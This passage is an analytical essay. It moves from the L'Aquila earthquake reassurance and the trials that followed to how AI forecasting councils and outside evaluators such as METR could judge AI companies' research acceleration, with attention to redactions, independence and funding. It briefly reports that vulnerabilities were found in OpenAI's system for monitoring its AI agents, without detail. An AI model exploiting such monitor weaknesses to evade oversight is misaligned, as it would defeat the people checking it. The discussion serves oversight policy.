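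Two of the scientists, Claudio Eva and Giulio Selvaggi, later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the energy theory. But the department had called the meeting because of Giuliani's claims and the region's press release, and according to the prosecutor, the minutes don't mention the theory. The experts dismissed an amateur's alarming claim but did not examine an official's reassuring one before it reached the public. They also published no statement of their own, and the formal minutes are dated the day of the earthquake.

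### Three messages

Residents needed to distinguish three messages.

| Message | Was it true on 31 March? | What a resident could sensibly do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giuliani's predictions have no sound basis | Yes | Ignore his dates |
| The chance of a large earthquake has risen but is still small | Yes | Go outside after a strong shock, and stay out of weak buildings |
| You are safe | No | Sleep indoors as usual |

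Seismologists could have put a rough number on the middle message. In 1988 Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues studied swarms in three other parts of Italy and found that a medium-sized shock in a swarm preceded a major earthquake within several days about 2% of the time. Grandori told Hall that the figure was probably similar around L'Aquila. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, said that such a shock can multiply the short-term risk by 100 to nearly 1,000.

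Refuting Giuliani gave nobody a reason to feel safer than before he spoke. If his method was worthless, he was as likely to raise an alarm before a quiet week as before an earthquake, so his alarm should not have changed anyone's estimate. A resident who put the chance of an earthquake at 2% before hearing him should have returned to 2%, not zero, after learning that his method was unsound.

Even a 2% chance of a major earthquake could justify a night outdoors. Spread over five days, that is 0.4% a night. The L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people and displaced about 65,000, which suggests that someone indoors had very roughly a 1 in 200 chance of dying. The risk of death from sleeping at home was therefore about 1 in 50,000 a night. A person who valued her life at $10 million should have been willing to give up $200 worth of comfort a night to avoid that risk, or $2,000 worth if her building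 was so weak that the chance of dying in an earthquake was 1 in 20. These figures would be lower if some of Grandori's major earthquakes were smaller than L'Aquila's. Evacuating the whole city would have required a higher chance of an earthquake, because it would have closed the city's businesses and hospital.

Jordan thought the experts "got trapped in the wrong conversation". Giuliani's claims had turned the issue into a yes-or-no question about whether an earthquake was coming, and any short answer was likely to mislead.

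### Did the message keep people indoors?

Two shocks of about magnitude 4 struck L'Aquila on the night of 5 April, at 10:48 pm and 12:39 am. Many families had a custom of leaving the house after a strong shock and staying out until morning. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake came at 3:32 am.

Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, told his family to get outside at once after the shock of 30 March. On 5 April he remembered the official assurances and persuaded them to stay in, and his wife and daughter died. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, told prosecutors that his family had gone to the castle grounds on 30 March. On 5 April they talked it over and stayed in, which he said broke their habit of going outside after a shock. His wife and two daughters died. Vittorini said that old people went outside that night, while those used to television, the internet and science stayed in.

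These accounts are specific, and they compare the same families before and after the interview. But people may also have been less afraid because the 30 March shock came in the afternoon and nothing worse had followed it. The witnesses were also explaining a terrible loss after the interview had become notorious. The prosecution counted 29 people who died after staying at home against their usual habit, about a tenth of the dead. Without a survey from that week, nobody knows how many other residents changed their habits, or how many who ignored the interview stayed in anyway. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues, in *The l'Aquila trial*, maintain that the reassurance came neither from the experts' meeting nor from the geophysics institute's reports, and that the media had a key role in how people saw the risk.

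### What the courts decided

The trial court convicted all seven defendants in October 2012 and sentenced each to six years. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld both rulings on 20 November 2015. AGI (2016) reported that De Bernardinis's sentence carried the benefits allowed by law, which normally means suspension. A separate court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

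| Question | Trial court | Appeal court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was this an official commission meeting? | Yes | No. Too few members came, and the department had used an emergency procedure. |
| Did the experts have to consider weak buildings? | Yes | No. No rule required it, and the meeting had a narrower purpose. |
| Who had to make sure the public heard correct information? | The experts and the department | The department alone |

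Both courts also had to decide whether words can cause a death when the listener makes the final choice. According to Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), the defence argued that the victims had decided freely and that this broke the chain of causation. The trial judge, Marco Billi, replied that people who had received false information had not chosen freely. He relied on a theory of "social representations", presented for the prosecution by a cultural anthropologist, which holds that scientific statements from an institution shape how a whole community behaves. Billi treated this theory as a scientific law.

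The appeal judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious", as Cartlidge (2015) reported in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*. They rejected the anthropologist's theory because nobody had tested it, measured its error rate or shown how it could prove false. They started instead from common experience, which suggests that people usually take notice when a public authority backed by science talks about a danger. They then looked at each victim separately:

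- Had the victim heard De Bernardinis and taken his words as reassuring?
- Did those words decide the victim to stay indoors, against an established habit of leaving?
- Would the victim otherwise still have been outside at 3:32?

De Bernardinis was convicted on the cases that passed this test. Another expert had told reporters only that nobody can predict earthquakes, and no witness named his interviews as a reason for staying indoors. The court attributed the harm to the promise of safety, not to the rejection of Giuliani's method.

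Crispi finds the appeal judgment unconvincing too. It showed that De Bernardinis could have foreseen that people would relax, but dealt poorly with whether he could have foreseen their deaths. The judges reasoned that nobody could rule out a strong earthquake, but that doesn't mean anyone could foresee one. Crispi also doubts that anyone can reconstruct what each victim would have done without the reassurance.

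Civil courts reached different conclusions about other victims. In 2022 a judge assigned 30% of the fault for deaths in one collapsed building to the victims, because they had gone to bed after two strong shocks, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022). L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that two years later an appeal court refused damages to the families of seven students. The court found that the students had stayed in by their own imprudent choice, not because officials had reassured them. The rulings could be consistent, since the evidence differed from victim to victim. But the courts blamed some residents for trusting that the danger was small, a few days after an official had told the city there was none.

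### Separating assessment from decision

The usual lesson from L'Aquila is to separate scientific assessment from the decision to act. In Jordan's words, "The role of science is to present information about hazards", while decision-makers combine that information with other information to protect the public. The international commission based its recommendations on the same division, and the appeal court in effect read it into Italian law.

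This division would have prevented some of the damage. De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, gave a scientific opinion before he had heard from any. The appeal judges held that he should have listened to the experts and then reported their view.

But L'Aquila also shows that, even with this division of roles, somebody still has to translate the assessment. There, "unlikely, but not totally excluded" became "no danger", and no scientist publicly contradicted it. Under the appeal court's ruling, they had no duty to. As in California in 2016, when an official notice misreported CEPEC's figures, the assessors needed to publish their own words the same day.

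A hazard assessment may also leave out what people need to know. In 1999 Barberi had compiled a survey that listed more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse, but participants barely discussed them at the meeting. Imperiale and Vanclay blame a narrow idea of risk that covers the chance of an earthquake but not the weakness of the houses or the lack of emergency plans. John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University, refused to sign the open letter in which more than 5,000 people supported the accused. He opposed prison for them but thought they should have reminded people of their earthquake drills. In a good division of labour, officials ask wider questions than "can anyone predict this?", and advisers can say when a question is too narrow.

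### How liability changes advice

Before the trial started, Boschi said, "Scientists have to shut up." International bodies warned that the risk of litigation could deter scientists from advising governments, according to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not “science on trial”*, saw a possible benefit, because Italian officials had sometimes played down dangers to calm the public and faced few consequences if they were wrong.

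Italian officials have also risked prosecution for raising the alarm. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then head of civil protection, ordered people out of several Tuscan villages during an earthquake swarm. No major earthquake followed, and he was investigated for causing panic. In 2009 he was president of the Major Risks Commission, though he did not attend the meeting in L'Aquila.

Suppose an earthquake has a 2% chance, and an adviser counts prison for a fatal reassurance as a loss of 100 and an investigation for a false alarm as a loss of 1.

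| What the law punishes | Expected loss from reassuring | Expected loss from raising the alarm | What a self-protective adviser does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms only | 0 | 0.98 | Reassures |
| Fatal reassurances only | 2 | 0 | Raises the alarm |
| Both | 2 | 0.98 | Raises the alarm, or says nothing if silence costs less than 0.98 |

None of these choices depends on what the public would gain or lose. In a round table published as Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, the legal scholar Domenico Notaro warned that if officials must answer for every outcome that uncertain science can't exclude, they will take extreme precautions without knowing whether these would help. In a case about the 1998 landslides at Sarno, the Court of Cassation had expected officials to imagine the most destructive possibility.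 Notaro welcomes the court's move away from that standard in the L'Aquila ruling, but doubts that it goes far enough.

The final ruling protects experts who advise behind closed doors, because it judges them by the science available at the time. It holds people responsible for public messages only if they take on the job of informing the public. A council that published its own verdicts would be doing that job. Publishing them would have helped L'Aquila's residents most, but it would also expose council members to the charge on which De Bernardinis was convicted. Lawmakers could protect members who publish an honest probability with their reasons and promptly correct mistakes, while keeping anyone who promises more safety than the evidence supports liable.

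### Rejecting an AI date without promising time

Suppose an AI council reviews a forecast that gives a 90% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and finds a serious error in the model behind it. The council should stop relying on the 90% figure, but the error is not evidence against that date. If the council's other evidence pointed to a 30% chance, its estimate should still be 30%. A minister who hears only "experts reject 2027 forecast" may put off preparations that a 30% chance would justify.

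This confusion could already have caused harm. titotal's 2025 critique found real faults in the models behind AI 2027, but it didn't show that transformative AI was far away. By November 2026, new evidence had led the AI Futures Project to expect a superhuman researcher in 2027. A government that had taken the critique as reassurance would have lost 17 months of preparation time.

A council could reduce the danger by always publishing its own range beside its verdict. For example, it could write, "The 90% estimate rests on an error. Credible estimates run from 10% to 50%, and we have found no evidence that it is safe to wait." The statement about waiting matters because the UN's scientific panel warns that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on, so a lack of convincing evidence for a date is a poor reason to do nothing.

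Researchers could also test such wording in the experiment on AI verdicts proposed after New Madrid, by asking people for their estimates before they see a forecast, after they see it, and after they read the verdict. If the average rises from 20% to 50% and then returns to 20%, the verdict has undone the bad forecast's effect. If it falls to 10%, the verdict has also given false reassurance.

A council's verdict on AI could mislead people for much longer than the L'Aquila interview did, because ministers may still quote it years after the evidence has changed. Each verdict should therefore have an expiry date, perhaps six months away, and list events that would end it sooner, such as a model completing a month-long research project unaided. Nobody asked the experts at L'Aquila to examine popular reasons for calm as closely as alarming forecasts, but the council should do so, for example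 when people claim that AI progress has stalled.

Fear of lawsuits might push members of an AI council to keep quiet about a danger or play it down, whereas it might push a body like the Italian commission to exaggerate. A company whose shares fell after an alarming verdict could sue within weeks, but a wrong reassurance might do no visible harm for years, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to hear the case. An AI council would therefore most need legal protection for its warnings.

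## Independence and access to evidence

Legal protection would help the members of an AI council speak frankly, but they would also need to know what is happening inside the AI companies. The companies hold most of the evidence and have a strong interest in what the council concludes. The earthquake councils have rarely had this problem, because almost anyone can get the data they use. Their independence has suffered more from the agencies that run them.

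### Who runs the earthquake councils

The USGS appoints NEPEC's members and decides when to ask for their advice. Cal OES set up CEPEC and appoints its members, although the council helps to find them. CEPEC's *Planning Meeting* (2026) lists a subcommittee that is looking for a volcano expert to fill the last seat.

| | NEPEC at its Parkfield meeting, 1984 | NEPEC today | CEPEC, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
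| Members counted | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Work for the USGS | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Work for the agency that the council advises | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The CEPEC figures leave out one ex-officio member from Cal OES. People from outside the USGS now have a majority on NEPEC, which they lacked among those present in 1984. That alone might not have fixed the Parkfield review. Thomas McEvilly worked at the University of California, Berkeley, not at the USGS, but he had studied the Parkfield earthquakes with one of the forecasters. Friendships and joint projects are harder to see than an expert's employer, and most experts in a small field have them.

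The best date for NEPEC's formation is 1979, the date in its proceedings, which USGS staff compiled in the following decade, closer to the event than the other sources. The USGS website gives 1980, and Blanpied and Arrowsmith wrote in August 2026 that 48 years had passed since the council's formation, which implies 1978. The 1978 date may refer to the first plans and the 1980 date to the formal start. CEPEC is older, since it was already preparing to examine James Whitcomb's prediction in 1976.

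The USGS let NEPEC lapse for roughly ten years before reviving it in 2006. The Parkfield earthquake came during the gap, in 2004, so the council that had endorsed the forecast could not examine why the date had been wrong. In their first call, in March 2006, the new members discussed why the USGS had brought the council back, and in May they heard a briefing on Parkfield. The USGS could halt NEPEC's reviews without dismissing members or suppressing findings, because the council depended on the agency to call its meetings.

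Meetings have since become rarer again. The USGS lists eight meetings of the full council from 2006 to 2010, ten over the next eleven years, and none after September 2021. The list may be out of date, because NEPEC was active in July 2026, when CEPEC considered NEPEC's request for help with an advisory plan for the Cascadia Subduction Zone, the offshore fault north of the San Andreas.

NEPEC was an independent advisory committee until recently. According to Blanpied and Arrowsmith, it is now a subcommittee of the Scientific Earthquake Studies Advisory Committee, which advises the USGS on its whole earthquake programme. NEPEC's chair, Ramon Arrowsmith, sits on both. The parent committee could notice if NEPEC stopped meeting, whereas in the 1990s nobody outside the USGS had that job. But the public may see less of NEPEC's work. As an independent committee, it normally had to announce its meetings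 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and it did so in 2019. Federal open-meeting rules generally don't cover a subcommittee that reports only to its parent, so public access may now depend on where NEPEC sends its advice.

CEPEC met irregularly for years but has kept to a schedule since November 2025, meeting again in March and July 2026. The two-hour July meeting had 13 agenda items, including a review of the emergency procedure, two short periods for public comment, and an item on a subcommittee that is working with NEPEC on a procedure for handling predictions and new methods. The two councils are still settling how to share this work after about half a century.

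### What an outsider can check

James Savage could criticise the Parkfield forecast without anyone's permission because the six earthquake dates and the method were published. Seismologists also share most of their earthquake catalogues, so CSEP could score ten years of daily forecasts and find a faulty rate in one model's files. Outsiders could therefore make up for a council that was too close to the forecasters, though it took them years.

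Anyone can look up the scores of released AI models, but only AI companies know how well their unreleased models perform, how much computing power each training run used, how far their training methods have improved, and how much of their research AI does. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the change will probably appear in these figures before it appears in public benchmarks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

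The fullest outside attempt so far to examine such evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis.

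According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

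| Estimate | Current pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, so those benchmarks can no longer measure much improvement. All of the benchmarks test well-specified tasks, but much of research is deciding what the task should be.

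METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. To turn the guess into a speed-up, let g be the current pace as a multiple of the earlier one and s the share of the increase that AI explains. Without AI, the pace would be 1 + (1 − s)(g − 1), so AI multiplies the pace by

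g / (1 + (1 − s)(g − 1))

With METR's central figures this is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

| Current pace | AI explains 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

The calculation leaves out any help AI already gave in 2024 and 2025. Its central figure matches the 1.7 on which the AI Futures Project based much of its November forecast, but METR's uncertainty ranges from slight help to a doubling or more. Reviewers would most like to narrow the uncertainty in the 80% figure, but the best evidence for doing so is secret.

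### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

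Boero (2026) reported in October, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's conclusions. A company that controls the evidence has less need for a veto, because readers may discount conclusions published without supporting evidence.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Even a reader who trusts METR to be honest can't tell whether another competent team would have concluded 1.4 or 2.5 from the same figures.

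Ajeya Cotra, who published the 2020 forecast based on the brain's computing capacity, now works at METR. Six weeks before the assessment came out, she proposed a standard that it could not meet. Writing in a personal capacity, she argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. She argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and learn which evaluators are good. Otherwise, a company could hire friendly evaluators without anyone knowing.

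Cotra also wants companies to learn from each other's reports how to keep AI under control. Anthropic said it redacted its report to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". An evaluator could in principle publish safety methods and withhold training methods. A measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research is hard to classify this way, because it shows both how urgent the danger is and how well a company's methods are working.

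In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave a second reason for secrecy, that some details could help malicious actors. It said outside evaluators let it be accountable without publishing everything, because they can share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. In November the public received the conclusions but little of the evidence.

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called them a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

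Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds that Anthropic gave. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the material, but showing it to a reader in confidence would help them only if the reader leaked it. The chance of a leak rises with the number of readers. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of a leak would be about 18% with 20 politicians and staff, and about 3% with three cleared reviewers. A small technical panel could therefore ask for more than a parliamentary committee can, provided Parliament trusted the panel.

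### The August risk report, public and private

METR's access corrected the public record in one case. Anthropic told the public in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this and reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems.

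The private version, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that rate, work that used to take 100 days takes 51, compared with 50 at exactly twice the pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but a minister could easily have taken "less than two" to mean that a twofold speed-up was still some way off.

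METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A council that received only the public version could have endorsed the finding of low risk without learning how close the models were to that threshold.

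METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, judging in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could sway the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research completely.

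Much of the evidence behind the February report was private too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes this but does not judge whether Anthropic was right to omit the evidence. By November, METR was telling readers how much the missing evidence mattered. This is better disclosure, although the public still can't see the evidence.

### How independent is METR?

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

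METR has disclosed most of its ties to AI companies. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. That is a fair description of auditing, but AI evaluation is a much younger field, and a council that applied the same rule strictly might exclude many of the people who can understand the evidence.

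METR has publicly criticised AI companies, which is some evidence of its independence. It said that Anthropic's February report was inadequate, that the August wording was less informative than it could have been, and that the November redactions were extensive. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. But readers can't tell whether METR's staff softened or left out other criticisms.

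Anthropic has answered part of the objection about staffing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace. Six people can investigate a question well, as METR's smaller team did, but they could not watch everything that happens in a large company.

SE Gyges's point about authority is the strongest, and the November assessment supports it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. A bank can't cancel part of an inspection this way. Companies can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had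 declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

Even honest evaluators have to consider whether a harsh report would jeopardise their future work with a company. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Suppose an evaluator expects to carry out ten more reviews at a company and thinks a harsh report has a 20% chance of ending the relationship. Publishing the report would then lose it two reviews on average. The evaluator might reasonably decide to leave out a critical paragraph to avoid that loss, and readers would not know about the omission.

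Companies can also benefit from choosing their evaluator, even if the evaluator is honest. If three competent teams would estimate speed-ups of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 from the same evidence, a company that knew their leanings could invite the first team and truthfully report an independent estimate of 1.5.

### Rules about money

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for organisations like METR, has published a standard called AEF-1. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* explains that AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations. Such policies can differ a good deal. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, manages the influence of money mainly by disclosing it, while METR refuses more of it than Transluce does.

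| | METR | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money from AI companies | Has accepted none | May accept it if it discloses it; received none in 2025 |
| Money from AI companies' employees | Refuses it from employees of frontier AI companies | Accepts it. In 2025, 32% of revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. |
| Free use of models | Accepts it | May accept it, and discloses it in the research concerned |
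| Staff with conflicts of interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Bars anyone who works for a company, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating its systems |

Anthropic employees' donations to Transluce came without restrictions, Transluce's policy forbids any funder to control its findings, and it holds no shares in AI companies. But if those donors stopped giving after a report they disliked, Transluce would lose nearly a third of its income. Transluce published this figure, so readers can take it into account. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. That wording does not quite cover donations from a company's staff.

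METR's stricter rule doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, so it might find it awkward to criticise either. It also uses significant free computing from the companies. Financial interests are also easier to regulate than opinions. Cotra's move from forecasting to METR shows how small the field is, and a council reviewing a forecast based on METR's measurements would have to consider whether METR's staff should vote. NEPEC's voting rule for working group members would suit such cases, since METR's staff could still explain their work to the voting members.

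### Remedies

Governments could reduce these problems by writing a council's independence into law, and each of the obvious provisions would leave something unsolved.

| Provision | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal access to company evidence | A company refusing access or cancelling a check | Members might be unable to publish what they saw |
| Funding set by law | A company or agency cutting off money after a harsh verdict | A legislature could still change the law |
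| Fixed terms | Officials replacing members who disagree with them | Officials could leave seats empty |
| A right to publish dissent | An agreed statement hiding disagreement | A dissenter might be unable to cite the evidence |
| A public list of what a company withheld | Readers mistaking partial evidence for all of it | Readers still couldn't check the conclusion |

A legal right of access would change the most, because evaluators would no longer fear losing the next invitation. The European Commission's power depends on an alert about a particular model. An AI council would need a wider power, since evidence on research speed may matter before any one model looks dangerous. The council should also have the right to choose its own questions. With that right, METR could have finished its check of Anthropic's computing power.

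If each assessment took 28 weeks of work, as METR's did, quarterly assessments of five companies would take 560 weeks a year, or about 12 full-time people. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost only $6 million a year. Hiring them would be harder than funding them, since AI companies want the same people. The money also needs to come from a source that can't easily withdraw it, such as a multi-year grant from the legislature or a levy that all the leading companies must pay.

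Fixed terms work best when they overlap. If a council has nine members serving nine-year terms and one leaves each year, a government in office for four years could appoint only four of them. But the long lapse of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council shows that secure terms aren't enough if the sponsoring agency decides when the council meets. The law would also have to require meetings at least every quarter, let the chair call extra ones, and keep members serving until their successors take office.

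A right to dissent would have been useful in November. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged the pace to be about twice the earlier one, which suggests that some disagreed. If a council reached such an estimate by seven votes to two, the two dissenters should be able to publish their own numbers and, as far as secrecy allows, their reasons.

METR already lists the evidence it could not describe, and a council could easily do the same. It could also publish two estimates, one from the evidence readers can see and one from all the evidence. If the public evidence alone supported a speed-up of 1.5 and the full evidence supported 2, readers would know how much of the estimate they were taking on trust.

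A council with legal access to unredacted evidence could also test how much an estimate depends on who makes it. It would choose a second team by lot, give them the same evidence, and have them record their own estimate before seeing the first team's. If both teams arrived at about 2, the public would have good reason to believe the conclusion even though it could not read the evidence. If the second team arrived at 1.3 instead, the council could publish both estimates without revealing any company's secrets.
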